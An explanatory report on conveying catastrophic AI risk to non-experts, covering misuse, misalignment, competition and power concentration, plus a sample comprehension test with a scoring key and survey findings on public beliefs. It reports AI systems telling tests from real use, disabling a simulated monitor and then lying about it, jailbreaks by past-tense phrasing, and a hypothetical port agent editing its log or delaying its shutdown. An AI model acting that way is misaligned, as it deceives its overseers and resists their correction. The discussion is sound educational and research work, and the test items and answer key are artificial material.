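# Explaining catastrophic AI risk to people without technical training

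## What there is to understand

Many of the scientists and executives who build artificial intelligence have warned that it could cause a catastrophe. Their arguments come mostly from computer science and philosophy, and the people who developed them wrote largely for colleagues. It matters whether people without technical training can follow these arguments, because elected governments are deciding what AI companies may build and how carefully they must test it, and almost no voters have ever trained an AI system.

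Leaving things to the experts works less well for catastrophic AI risk than for many technical subjects, because the experts disagree. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence to which more than 100 specialists contributed, found that some researchers think AI could plausibly lead to human extinction while others think such outcomes implausible. A voter who defers has to choose which experts to trust, and that is hard to do well without some idea of what they disagree about. Voters also need to know how the harm would come about to judge whether a proposed law would prevent it. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, made a similar point in a statement quoted in The Straits Times' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns*: "The world cannot govern what it cannot understand."

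The best-known warning about catastrophic AI risk does not explain how a catastrophe would happen. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a 22-word statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" ought to be "a global priority alongside" work on other threats to whole societies, with pandemics and nuclear war as its examples. The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. No leader of Meta signed. The statement was deliberately short. According to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), its preamble explained that people found it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and that a short text might open up discussion. Dan Hendrycks,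 the Center's director, told the broadcaster ABC that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are", according to Vincent's *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*. He listed the routes to disaster separately, including AI-made biological weapons, in an email to another broadcaster, according to Bova's *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI's Threat to Humanity* (2023).

Catastrophic risk is the possibility of harm on the scale of mass death or the collapse of societies. Existential risk is the possibility of human extinction, or of a permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its future. The two overlap a good deal, but some disasters fit only one definition. An engineered plague that killed a tenth of the world's population would be catastrophic but not existential, because the survivors could still rebuild. If people permanently lost the ability to decide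 anything important for themselves, that would be an existential disaster even if nobody died. In either case, a listener has to understand the chain of causes by which an AI system, or somebody's use of one, would lead to the harm.

### How AI systems are made

The mechanisms rest on a few facts about AI, and none of these needs any mathematics.

Programmers write ordinary software line by line, so when a payroll program gets the tax wrong, someone can find the faulty line. To make a modern AI system, developers instead set up a network of simple processing units with adjustable connections between them, feed it billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or sound, and let an algorithm adjust the connections whenever the network makes a mistake. Later, they reward the outputs they like and penalise the ones they don't. The resulting system does useful things, but nobody wrote its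 behaviour line by line. Developers choose the examples and rewards, but they do not directly choose what the system learns from them.

Developers also cannot look inside an AI system to check what it has learned. That learning is spread across billions or trillions of numbers, and researchers often cannot trace how a particular question led to a particular answer. Bengio and colleagues warn that the existing techniques for inspecting a system's inner workings need major simplifying assumptions and can mislead people who use them wrongly. So developers mostly test systems by giving them tasks and watching what they do. These tests can miss problems. Researchers have got past safeguards by putting a harmful request into the past tense, and some systems now distinguish a test from real use and behave differently in each. The UN's scientific panel on AI, a group of 40 independent experts, concluded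 in July 2026 that there are "no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions", as The Citizen reported in *UN report highlights opportunities, risks and governance dilemmas of AI*.

The last thing to understand is what "agents" means in that sentence. Unlike a chatbot, which answers and then waits, an agent gets a goal in ordinary language and works through many steps with little supervision, using tools such as a web browser, a memory and the ability to run programs. The same UN panel estimated that the complexity of the tasks AI can manage was doubling every four to seven months, The Straits Times reported. Someone who pictures only a chatbot will reasonably wonder what harm a paragraph of text could do, so the difference between agents and chatbots is probably the first fact to include in an explanation.

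People can understand the risk without knowing what kind of chip the developers used or settling whether a machine could be conscious. Bengio and colleagues define even "deception" by what a system puts out and the effect it has on people, and assume nothing about inner experience. "Goal" can similarly mean whatever the system's behaviour steers towards, much as a satnav directs a driver towards the address someone entered.

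### Misuse

Misuse means people deliberately using AI to do harm. Biological weapons are the standard case:

1. Somebody wants to kill a great many people and doesn't know how.
2. An AI system supplies knowledge that used to take years in a laboratory to acquire, including help when an experiment fails.
3. The system's safeguards do not stop this, because the person disguises the request, or downloads a freely available system and strips the safeguards out.
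4. The person gets hold of materials and equipment and makes a working weapon.
5. They release it, and it spreads faster than health services can contain it.

Critics mostly dispute step 4. They grant that an AI system may know a lot. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology procedures. But a novice would still have to buy the equipment, obtain regulated materials and carry out delicate work by hand, and some experts think these barriers remain high. This is hard to test, because a realistic experiment might break national security law or a weapons treaty. Researchers instead give people harmless stand-in tasks and compare those who have an AI system with those who have only the internet. Early trials found little or no advantage from AI, but a later one found a substantial advantage. Several companies added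 safeguards to their new systems in 2025 because they could not rule out that the systems would help beginners.

*Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, an AI Impacts list that pairs each argument with objections, notes that weapons destructive enough to threaten extinction may not be feasible soon, even with fairly advanced AI. This objection applies to existential risk, but it does much less to weaken the claim that misuse could kill millions.

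### Loss of control through misalignment

Loss of control means AI systems acting against their operators' wishes in ways that people cannot stop or correct. Misalignment is a mismatch between what a system pursues and what its makers intended. Bengio and colleagues describe two experiments that make it seem less exotic. In one, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game, and during training the coin always sat in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. In the other, people gave feedback on a system's answers, and the system became better at convincing them that it was right without being right more often. Both systems learned what their training rewarded, which was close to what people wanted but not the same.

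The argument goes from there to catastrophe as follows:

1. Developers build agents that pursue goals over long stretches of work, because customers will pay for them.
2. Training leaves one of these agents pursuing something its makers did not intend, and the tests miss it.
3. People who noticed would correct the agent or switch it off, and it would then fail to reach its goal. So it conceals what it is doing, or resists.
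4. It is capable enough, and has enough access to computers, money or machinery, that people cannot stop it.
5. It carries on at people's expense, and they die or lose control of their future for good.

Step 3 is based on an idea researchers call instrumental convergence. Staying in operation helps with almost any goal, so systems with very different goals could all come to protect themselves. The machine doesn't need to fear death for this to happen, though the step tends to strike newcomers as science fiction.

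People disagree most about step 4. Those who find the scenario implausible argue that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour first. The everyday version is that someone can always pull the plug. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with a background in machine learning, and 35% agreed that we can always just turn off AIs that behave badly. In the same survey, 37% expected future AIs to be tools without goals of their own, which would break the chain much earlier. About half expected advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation. Only around one in ten of the people Field emailed replied, so these figures are only a rough guide to where the disagreement lies.

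Experiments give some support to step 3. When researchers told AI systems to reach a goal "at all costs", some disabled a simulated monitoring mechanism and then gave false accounts of what they had done. On step 4, Bengio and colleagues judged from evidence up to December 2025 that the systems of the time lacked the abilities needed for real loss of control. The evidence has changed somewhat since then. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI names three conditions for loss of control: a system pursues a goal its makers did not intend, it is able to achieve that goal, and nothing in its environment stops it. The panel found that all three were present when OpenAI's agents breached the company Hugging Face that summer. Its default explanation is still the mundane one that people had neglected basic cybersecurity,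 and it does not predict a severe loss of control.

### Competition that erodes caution

Rivalry between developers adds to the risk indirectly. It reduces the precautions against misuse and loss of control, which makes both more likely.

1. Several companies, and the governments behind them, believe that whoever leads in AI will gain a lasting advantage.
2. Careful testing costs money and delays a release.
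3. A company that takes the time loses customers to one that doesn't. Each therefore trims its precautions, even if all of them would prefer a world in which everybody was careful.
4. Most of the harm from a bad release would fall on outsiders, so the company's own accounts give it little reason to hold back.
5. Somebody releases a dangerous system, or puts it in charge of something important, before anyone knows how to keep it safe.

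The contested claim is step 3, that competition reduces caution. AI Impacts objects that nobody knows which way AI will push the world's many competitive situations. Companies also have selfish reasons to be careful, because accidents and misuse put customers off. In 2025, 12 companies published or updated plans for managing the risks of more capable systems. Most such commitments are voluntary, though, and Bengio and colleagues found little evidence on how well they work. The objection seems strongest for ordinary defects, which customers notice and complain about. It is weaker for a rare disaster, because customers can't tell a product with a small chance of causing one from a safe product until the disaster happens.

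### Concentration or surrender of power

In this last mechanism no machine has to rebel, and nobody has to intend any harm.

1. AI systems become better and cheaper than people at more and more kinds of decision.
2. Firms, public offices and armies hand these decisions over one at a time, usually for a sensible reason, and those that hold out fall behind.
3. People lose the skill and the habit of checking the results. Whoever runs the systems also depends less on the workers and officials whose refusal used to act as a brake.
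4. Control settles with a handful of owners, or with no human being in particular.
5. By the time most people object, they have no means of taking it back.

There is evidence for some of the early steps. In an experiment with 2,784 participants that Bengio and colleagues cite, people were less likely to correct an AI system's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. Computing power is also concentrated. The United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15%, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). These findings are far from showing that people will surrender control of the future to AI, or that whoever owns the computers will rule.

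Critics mainly dispute the move from step 2 to step 4, from handing over decisions to losing control. Their reason, according to AI Impacts, is that people do not generally become powerless by owning software that is far better than they are at something, even when it makes many "decisions" while carrying out their wishes. Companies are also more competent than any individual, yet people keep them in check by watching how they behave and taking their business elsewhere, and might do the same with AI systems. This is a good reply as long as people can still tell a trustworthy system from an untrustworthy one, but step 3 puts that ability in doubt. Bengio and colleagues write much less about this passive loss of control than about the active kind, and they call it highly speculative that many small losses of autonomy could add up to a large effect on society.

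### Awareness, comprehension, concern, agreement and support

People can respond to these arguments in several ways that are easily confused. Awareness is having heard that some people warn of an AI catastrophe. Comprehension is being able to restate a mechanism, answer questions about it and apply it to a new case. Concern is how worried a person says they are, regardless of how much they understand. Agreement is thinking the claim is true. Support for a policy is favouring a particular measure, such as compulsory safety tests.

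People can be aware of AI risk, worry about it, or agree with a warning about it without understanding it. For example, Denise, who runs a hair salon, might hear on the radio that scientists have compared AI with nuclear war, and forget about it by lunchtime. She would be aware of the warning, but nothing more. Or she might watch a clip of marching robots, sleep badly for a week, and explain the danger by saying that the machines will start to hate us. She would be very concerned, but none of the four mechanisms involves hatred. Or a pollster might read her the 2023 statement, and she might agree with it because the people who signed it sound as if they should know. She wouldn't be worried, and she couldn't explain the risk to her sister.

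Now imagine that a customer explains the argument about competition to Denise without mentioning that any scientists have warned about AI. Denise sees the point immediately. A salon that skips the allergy test before colouring someone's hair can fit in more appointments, which puts pressure on the careful salon down the road. She can restate the steps and has come up with her own example. Then she says she doesn't believe the argument, because a salon that burns a client's scalp goes out of business in this town. She has comprehension without awareness, agreement or concern, and she has found the disputed step on her own.

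People can support an AI policy for reasons unrelated to catastrophic risk. Denise might sign a petition for strict licensing of AI companies because her nephew can no longer find work as an illustrator, without having thought about catastrophe. Or she might understand loss of control, think it likely, worry about it, and still vote against licensing because she expects companies abroad to continue anyway.

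Many professionals also think the risks deserve concern without knowing the technical terms. In Field's survey, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, yet 63% had either never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. People can have the idea without knowing the name, and roughly half the sample expected self-preservation drives to emerge, which is more or less what the term describes. Field also found that the people who knew the vocabulary least tended to worry least, and suggests that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity. That may be so, but knowing the term correlated only weakly with rejecting the view that the risks are overstated (0.23, where 1 would be a perfect match), and people who are already worried have more reason to learn the terms.

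## How to test whether someone has understood

Asking people whether they understand something, as Field did with the vocabulary of AI safety, is the quickest test, but people seem to be bad at judging their own knowledge of AI. *Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026) pooled three studies that compared people's ratings of their own AI knowledge with their scores on a test. The correlation was 0.055, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match. The exact number deserves little weight, because all three studies came from one research programme and one of them reported inconsistent figures. But *How to Assess AI Literacy* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), which gave both kinds of questionnaire to 288 teachers in Taiwan, also found that ratings and scores matched poorly, with some teachers overrating themselves and others underrating themselves.

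To measure comprehension, then, a researcher has to set people a task they can get wrong.

### What to ask

The most direct test is to ask people to explain the argument in their own words. Guessing is almost impossible, and the marker can see exactly which step is missing. But the task favours fluent writers and takes a long time to mark, and someone with a good memory can repeat sentences they read two minutes earlier. It helps to ask for an example as well. Denise can't have been reciting when she turned the rivalry between AI companies into one between hair salons.

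Multiple-choice questions are much easier to mark, but they only work if the wrong answers are tempting. One of Zhang and colleagues' questions concerns "temperature", a setting that makes a chatbot's answers more varied. Teachers had to pick which of four tasks about a video game called for a high temperature. All four are sensible things to ask a chatbot, but only inventing new costumes for the characters benefits from variety, so having heard the word isn't enough. Such questions are hard to write. Markus, Carolus and Wienrich (2025) tested 107 questions on 514 German speakers for *Objective Measurement of AI Literacy* and kept 51. They estimated that, for 29 of the 107, a guess would be right more than 35% of the time.

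A better sign of understanding is whether someone can say what would happen in a case they haven't seen before. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) used this approach in the survey for *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*. They wrote 24 short scenarios about a fictional chatbot called Waso, including one in which somebody asks it for recipes for a friend with a nut allergy, and asked 960 Americans what could go wrong. Drawing on research on learning, they argue that people need to grasp an underlying mechanism to think about situations nobody has shown them. This matters a great deal for catastrophic risk, because a real catastrophe would probably differ in its details from the story used to explain it.

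The last task is to name the strongest objection to the argument. Someone who can do this knows which steps the argument depends on. "The developers would notice first" counts because it disputes one of those steps, whereas "It's science fiction" doesn't count because it disputes none of them and could be said of any claim about the future.

All of these questions should ask what follows according to the argument. A sceptic who understands the argument, if asked "Why would an AI system resist being switched off?", would honestly answer that it wouldn't. If the marker gives him zero for that, the test has measured whether he agrees with the argument, not whether he understands it.

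### A sample test for loss of control

The following illustrative test takes about ten minutes. Anyone who wanted to use it would first have to try it out and revise it.

1. Some researchers argue that people could lose control of an advanced AI system. Explain to a friend, in about five sentences, how they think this would happen. You don't have to agree with them.

2. According to the argument, why might an AI system try to avoid being switched off?
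   - A. It has become conscious and is afraid to die.
   - B. It cannot achieve its goal while it is off.
   - C. Its makers programmed it to protect itself.
   - D. It has come to see people as enemies.

3. Developers test a system for a month, and it does everything they ask. According to the argument, what have they learned?
   - A. It is pursuing what they intended.
   - B. It is hiding something from them.
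   - C. It behaves well in tests, but might still be pursuing something else.
   - D. Nothing, because tests tell you nothing about AI.

4. A port uses an AI agent to schedule its cranes. In training, the developers rewarded it for every ship that the log showed leaving on time. The agent can edit the log and send messages to staff. On Thursday it reads an email in which the manager says she will shut it down on Friday, because ships have been leaving late. According to the argument, what might the agent do before Friday, and why? What could the port have done beforehand to make this less dangerous?

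5. What is the best reason to doubt the argument, and which step does it attack?

The scoring key gives a maximum of 11 marks:

- Question 1 (4 marks): one mark each for saying that training can leave a system with a goal its makers didn't intend; that they may fail to notice; that correction or shutdown would get in the way of the goal, so the system hides or resists; and that it is capable enough, or has enough access, that people can't stop it. Technical terms earn nothing extra. An answer that explains the resistance by hatred or fear loses the third mark.
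- Question 2 (1 mark): B.
- Question 3 (1 mark): C. People who choose A have missed the problem, while B and D attract people who have picked up the alarm without the reasoning.
- Question 4 (3 marks): one mark for an action that keeps the agent running or hides the problem, such as changing the log or persuading staff to postpone the shutdown; one for explaining that the agent is pursuing on-time entries in the log, which it can't produce once it is off; and one for a precaution that would interrupt the chain, such as keeping the log out of its reach. Revenge on the manager earns nothing.
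- Question 5 (2 marks): one mark for an objection that would break the argument if it were true, and one for naming the step.

Here are two answers to question 1. Martin, who is frightened, writes: "They'll get cleverer than us, decide we're vermin and wipe us out, and nobody will be able to stop them." He gets one mark, for the last step. Denise writes: "They reward it for good results, so it ends up chasing the results and not what they really wanted. Nobody spots it. If they did they'd turn it off, so it keeps quiet, and by then it's running so much that they can't. I don't believe a word of it, because somebody would notice the electricity bill." She gets all four marks, and her objection is a decent start on question 5.

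A total score is not enough to show understanding, because someone could collect six marks by memorising the argument and answering both multiple-choice questions correctly, and still have no idea what the port's agent might do. Verí proposes that in workplace tests of AI skill, a strong result in one area should not make up for failure in another, and the same rule makes sense here. A reasonable standard would be three marks on question 1, correct answers to both multiple-choice questions, two marks on question 4 and one on question 5.

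Two people should mark every written answer separately, without knowing whether the writer has read an explanation. Specialists, including some who reject the argument, should check the answer key. Li and colleagues had eight experts review their scenarios and moved two scenarios to a different category as a result. The test should end with separate, unscored questions about whether the person believes the argument and how worried they are.

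### What the existing tests cover

Until recently, most measures of AI literacy asked people to rate themselves. Verí cites a review from mid-2024 that found 13 such questionnaires and only three tests. Researchers have since added several good tests. AICOS, built by Markus and colleagues, covers applying, creating, detecting and understanding AI, along with AI ethics and generative AI. A 12-question version followed in 2026, with results from 2,131 German-speaking adults for comparison; their median score was 8. GLAT, a 20-question test of generative AI published in 2025, predicted students' performance on tasks with an AI tool better than their self-ratings did. A 2026 test, given to 800 adults in Israel, also covers how people know whether a claim about AI is reliable, and how AI affects society.

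None of these tests lists misalignment, loss of control or any other route to catastrophe among the areas it covers. An individual question might touch on one, since the ethics part of AICOS includes safety. Li and colleagues' scenarios come closest. They include malicious use and safeguards that don't work, but they are based on publicly reported incidents and the ways people use chatbots now, and the harm is on that scale. Verí also found no validated test of whether a person can supervise an AI agent, for example by limiting its permissions or noticing that its plan has gone wrong. Someone could have this practical skill without ever having heard the argument about loss of control.

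A literacy test is therefore a poor substitute for the sample test above. A programmer could get 12 out of 12 on the short AICOS and still explain the danger as badly as Martin does. There is also some doubt about how well literacy scores predict what people can do in practice, which *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited* (2025) examines.

### What agreement with the 2023 statement tells us

The best-known figures on public opinion about catastrophic AI risk vary a lot. They come from polls that ask people whether they agree with the Center for AI Safety's statement. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, estimated in June 2023 that 59% of American adults agreed and 26% disagreed. A month later, YouGov found that 70% of voters agreed, according to the AI Policy Institute's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches*. *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative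 AI* (Hirabayashi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) reported that only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed in April 2024.

Part of the variation comes from who answered. Rethink Priorities recruited 2,407 adults online and adjusted the results to match the population by age, education, party and several other characteristics. YouGov questioned 1,001 voters, also online, for a new institute that openly campaigns for caution about AI. The institute had a reason to publicise a high number, although that doesn't make the 70% wrong. Hirabayashi and colleagues emailed every Harvard undergraduate, got 326 replies and kept the 273 that passed a reading check. Young people were also the most likely to disagree in Rethink Priorities' poll, but a majority of them still agreed, so age probably explains only some of the gap. Computer science students were over-represented in the Harvard sample, and students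 who had taken an AI class agreed more often, so the figure for the whole student body may be a little below 40%. The highest figure comes from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026). Of 89 people who had come to hear a talk based on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, 93% agreed with the statement before the talk began.

The answer options in a poll also affect its results. In a British poll by the consultancy Public First, 48% agreed, 12% disagreed and about 40% took neither side. Agreement was lower than the 59% in Rethink Priorities' American poll, but the ratio of agreement to disagreement was higher, at four to one compared with little more than two to one. If a pollster makes it easy to answer "neither" or "don't know", agreement and disagreement both fall, and a headline that reports only agreement will mislead.

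Small changes in wording can change what a poll measures. The summary of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *International survey of public opinion on AI safety*, a poll in nine countries for the British government in October 2023, quotes the statement without the words "from AI". Agreement ranged from 40% in Germany to 56% in South Korea, but if respondents saw that version, they may have been agreeing that something should be done about extinction risks in general, including asteroids. Answers about the likelihood of extinction are even more sensitive to wording. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 76% of voters believed AI "could eventually" threaten the existence of the human race. Three months earlier, Rethink Priorities had estimated that 66% of adults thought extinction from AI "not at all likely". When it asked for a percentage in June, it estimated that half the population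 put the chance at 15% or more. Hardly anyone can have changed their mind that quickly, and worry about AI had barely moved. Many people probably had no settled view, so their answers depended on how the question was asked.

A person who agrees with the CAIS statement on AI has shown only that they don't object to a sentence that many eminent people have signed. They may still not know how AI might cause extinction, which the statement doesn't explain. People may not even be agreeing to the same thing. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* points out that "alongside" pandemics and nuclear war could mean that AI is just as important, in roughly the same class, or merely somewhere on the list. When asked to explain their answers, many who agreed just repeated that AI was risky. Those who disagreed gave more varied reasons, and some objected only to the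 comparison with nuclear war.

Agreement also doesn't imply much concern. In the poll where 59% agreed, 68% worried about AI only a little or not at all in their daily lives. When Hirabayashi and colleagues asked students to write down their biggest concerns about AI, 44 answers were about jobs and nine were about extinction. According to AI Impacts, which has collected many American polls, fewer than 1% of people name AI as the most important political issue.

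### Who thinks of AI without a prompt

To avoid leading people towards an answer, the Existential Risk Observatory asks Americans to list the three events they think most likely to cause human extinction within a hundred years. It counts anyone who mentions AI as aware of AI risk, and accepts "robots" and "computers" but not "technology". The share counted as aware was 7% in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024 and 24% in the latest survey, which had 300 respondents.

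The survey describes its method as rough, since some participants don't take the questions seriously and some contradict themselves. It says that the 24% doesn't mean much by itself, but that the rise in awareness is more certain. With 300 people, the margin of error is about five percentage points either way, so if the earlier surveys were the same size, chance wouldn't easily produce the rise from 15% to 24%. The earlier rise from 12% to 15% could be noise.

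Readers of the results pointed out that someone may know all about AI risk and still rank three other dangers higher. The author accepted this but doubted it mattered much, since few other causes of extinction worry many people. A bigger problem for measuring comprehension is that Martin would count as aware, and so would anyone who wrote "robots" after watching a film the night before. Still, the question is better than asking for a probability. When the Observatory tried this, many people gave a number, sometimes a high one, without seeing any existential risk from AI.

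### Faults in the design of a study

A good test can still give a misleading result if the study that uses it is weak. Kestin and Soares's survey is a useful example because they discuss many of its limits themselves. They asked the audience at a Harvard book talk the same questions before and after the talk. About 180 people came, 129 answered the first survey, 113 answered the second, and 89 answered both.

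These people had chosen to spend an evening on a book about extinction, and nobody knows how the rest of the public would have reacted. This self-selection continued in the second survey, because anyone who left early or got bored was less likely to fill it in.

Respondents may also have given the answer they thought was wanted, which is called a demand effect. They had just listened for about an hour to Soares and a moderator, who put objections to him, and it was fairly obvious how a persuaded person would answer. Anonymous polling reduces that pressure but can't remove it. Comprehension tests suffer less, since a respondent who wants to please the researcher still has to know the correct answers. Kestin and Soares also waited until after the talk to ask people how much they had known about the subject beforehand, and by then the talk could have changed what people counted as "a great deal".

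Kestin and Soares had no control group of similar people who answered the questions twice without hearing the talk. People may answer differently the second time just because they have had an hour to think. The problem is worse with a comprehension test, because the multiple-choice options in the first round reveal parts of the argument. The remedy is to split people at random into two groups. One group reads the explanation, the other reads an equally long text on an unrelated subject, such as the history of the telephone, and both take the test once, afterwards.

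Finally, the second survey came straight after the event, and people may since have forgotten much of what they learned. Researchers should test them again after a month or so, with a new case in place of the port. They also need to retest the control group, because people in both groups could learn something from a big AI news story in the meantime.

### How many people to test

Suppose that 30% of people who read about telephones meet the standard for comprehension, and a researcher hopes that a good explanation raises this to 40%. Two conventions decide how many people she needs. She accepts a 5% risk of announcing a difference when there isn't one, which puts the number 1.96 into the formula. She also wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real (80% "power"), which puts in 0.84. The average of 30% and 40% is 35%, so the number in each group is:

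n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.35 × 0.65) + 0.84 × √(0.30 × 0.70 + 0.40 × 0.60)]² ÷ (0.40 − 0.30)²

The top of the fraction is about 3.56 and the bottom is 0.01, which gives 356 people in each group, or 712 altogether. The formula divides by the square of the expected improvement, so a smaller improvement takes far more people to detect. She would need only 93 per group to detect a rise from 30% to 50%, but nearly 1,400 per group for a rise from 30% to 35%. Kestin and Soares's 89 people, divided into two groups, would have been too few to detect even the 20-point rise.

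If she relies on a single multiple-choice question with four options, she also has to allow for guessing. If everyone either knows the answer or picks at random, 30% correct means that only about 7% know it, and 40% correct means that 20% do. A ten-point rise in correct answers would then mean that the share of people who know the answer had roughly tripled. This correction is only rough, because real respondents don't guess evenly, especially when the wrong answers are tempting.

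Anyone who plans to test people again later also needs to recruit more of them than the formula gives. If 40% don't come back after a month, each group has to start with 594 people to finish with 356.

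## What people believe before anyone explains

People who have never studied AI still have ideas about how it works, and they judge explanations by those ideas. If someone thinks a chatbot is a sort of talking encyclopaedia, the claim that it might resist being switched off will sound absurd to them, however clearly it is explained. So it helps to find out what people think before explaining.

The standard way to do this comes from Granger Morgan, Baruch Fischhoff, Ann Bostrom and Cynthia Atman, who described it in *Risk Communication: A Mental Models Approach* (2002). A mental model is a person's own picture of how something works, which they use to predict what it will do. The method goes roughly like this:

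1. Specialists draw a diagram of what causes the harm, with an arrow wherever one thing affects another.
2. Researchers interview a few dozen lay people. They begin with something as open as "Tell me about radon" and follow up only on what the person brings up.
3. They compare the interviews with the diagram, and note which arrows people leave out, which they get wrong and what they add.
4. They give a questionnaire to a larger sample to find out how common each belief is.
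5. They write an explanation that deals with the gaps that matter, try it on readers and revise it.

An early case involved radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground and can cause lung cancer. Some interviewees believed that radon contaminates a house permanently, probably because they had heard this about other radioactive material. The gas decays within days, so a house becomes much safer once the owner stops more from building up. Someone who thinks the damage is permanent has little reason to test for radon, and a leaflet of accurate cancer statistics wouldn't change that.

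The numbered arguments at the start of this report could serve as a first draft of the specialists' diagram for AI. An interviewer might ask, "How could AI do serious harm, if you think it could?", and then keep asking how that would happen until the person has nothing to add. She shouldn't ask whether an AI system might resist being switched off, because that would put the idea into the person's head. Martin, who thinks the machines will decide we are vermin, already believes that people might be unable to stop them. But he thinks the danger comes from hatred rather than training, so an explanation for him can be short and focus mostly on how training produces the wrong goal.

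Researchers could use this method for AI risk if they marked which arrows are disputed. Specialists agreed about how radon gets into a basement, but they disagree about several arrows in any diagram of an AI catastrophe. Without those marks, researchers would record Denise's remark about the electricity bill as a gap in her knowledge, when she has raised an objection.

Polls are a poor substitute for such interviews because the pollster chooses the possible answers in advance, but they give some idea of what an interviewer would hear.

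### How people think a chatbot works

In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, and the polling firm Tavern Research surveyed 2,301 American adults and weighted the results to match the population. Mishra (2026) separately analysed the full published data in *How do people think AI works?* In the survey, 86% said that chatbots write and answer questions with text. When asked how a chatbot produces an answer, only 28% correctly said that it guesses which words should come next from patterns it has learned, close to the 25% expected if people had picked at random from the four options. Another 45% thought that it looks up the exact answer in a database, 21% that it follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6% that a human being writes each reply.

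Mishra found that regular users did no better, with 27% answering correctly and 44% choosing the database. This makes sense because an answer looks much the same to the user whether the system retrieved it or composed it. People also use chatbots for tasks they used to do with search engines. In the interviews for CNTI's *Chatbot Experience*, people in the United States and India described chatbots as a faster way to find information than searching the web, and one had largely replaced the Chrome browser with AI tools. Many chatbots can now search the web before they reply, so a respondent who had seen one do this had some reason to choose the database.

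Mishra worries that people who think an AI system is a database will trust its false answers. The belief also makes catastrophic risk harder to understand, because a database has no goals and does nothing until somebody consults it. Someone who believes this can easily see how a criminal might look up something dangerous, but will struggle to see how the system could act against the people who run it.

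Knowing that a chatbot predicts words might not help people understand the risk much better. They could reasonably conclude that it is a fancy version of the autocomplete on a phone, and just as harmless. That description leaves out the later stage of training, when developers reward some outputs and penalise others, and the tools that let an agent do things other than write.

When asked how AI systems learn to write, 39% of respondents correctly said that the systems read huge amounts of text. Another 33% thought that programmers wrote down rules for how to write, and 23% thought that people typed in the answers to millions of questions. So 56% chose an answer in which people put the behaviour in by hand. Graduates, frequent users and the youngest adults were more likely to answer correctly, while older people tended to choose the programmers' rules.

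People also disagree about whether AI systems have intentions. Verasight's *People are not convinced AI assistants have intentions* reports a September 2025 poll of 353 American adults about the AI assistant they mainly use. 47% said that it probably or definitely has no intentions, 37% said that it probably or definitely does, and 16% weren't sure. The margin of error is nearly seven points either way. Either belief can make the risk harder to explain. People who see intentions may, like Martin, expect malice, and people who see none may think that loss of control is impossible, although the argument only requires an AI to have a goal in the sense that a satnav has one.

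### The belief that AI faults are ordinary bugs

After decades of updating their computers and phones, most people know that software faults can do real damage and that competent people can find them and fix them for good. Someone who knows little about AI except that it is software will naturally assume that the same is true of AI.

But an AI system that misbehaves usually has no faulty line of code to find, and there are far too many training examples for anyone to check. FineWeb, a public collection of web text for training AI, contains about 11 trillion words. A person reading 250 words a minute without stopping would need more than 85,000 years to finish it. Developers who notice bad behaviour therefore tend to train the system further, on better examples or with different rewards, and test it again. This often works for the requests they test, but they can't be sure it works for requests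 they haven't thought of, such as harmful ones phrased in the past tense.

The belief that AI failures are ordinary bugs keeps people from accepting the second step of the loss-of-control argument, in which training leaves an agent pursuing something its makers did not intend, and the tests miss it. People who hold this belief assume that a system can have a strange goal only if a programmer wrote it in, and that a programmer who noticed it could take it out. The later steps, about hiding and resisting, depend on accepting this one. This is why "Its makers programmed it to protect itself" is a tempting wrong answer in the sample test. Some members of the public reason the same way. When Rethink Priorities surveyed people about the 2023 extinction statement, one respondent wrote of AI that "It will only do as programed." Another reasoned that companies clearly control exactly what their systems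 do, since most of them manage to filter out illegal and sexual content.

Some problems with AI can be fixed, and an explainer who says otherwise is overcorrecting. Ordinary software surrounds every AI system and controls which files it can open and which messages it can send. If the port's scheduling agent can edit the log it is judged by, a programmer can remove that permission in an afternoon. Retraining also reduces many faults. But unlike with ordinary software, developers can't read through the AI system to confirm that a fault is gone.

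It is unclear how many people hold this belief. The nearest figure is the 33% who thought that programmers wrote the rules, but Searchlight asked where the behaviour came from, not whether anyone could repair it. Some people may have an even vaguer picture. A person who can't tell a photograph from a screenshot of it may think of a computer as a sealed box that sometimes breaks and that an expert can fix. Others may simply be sure that humans will always be in charge. For these people the obstacle is confidence in experts, or in people generally, and a lesson about code and training might not change it. A researcher could tell these beliefs apart in an open interview, but probably not with a multiple-choice question.

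### Why people reject the extinction statement

In 2023, Rethink Priorities asked 1,101 Americans whether they agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement and then had them briefly explain their answer, which came closer to an open interview. It sorted the replies of the 342 who disagreed by the reasons they gave, and a reply could count under more than one reason.

| Reason for disagreeing | Share of the 342 | What people typically wrote |
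|---|---|---|
| Other priorities | 36% | Climate change, war or pandemics matter more |
| Not extinction | 23.4% | AI won't wipe out humanity, though it may do other harm |
| Not yet | 21.6% | AI is too weak to worry about now |
| Under our control | 8.8% | People program AI, regulate it or can switch it off |
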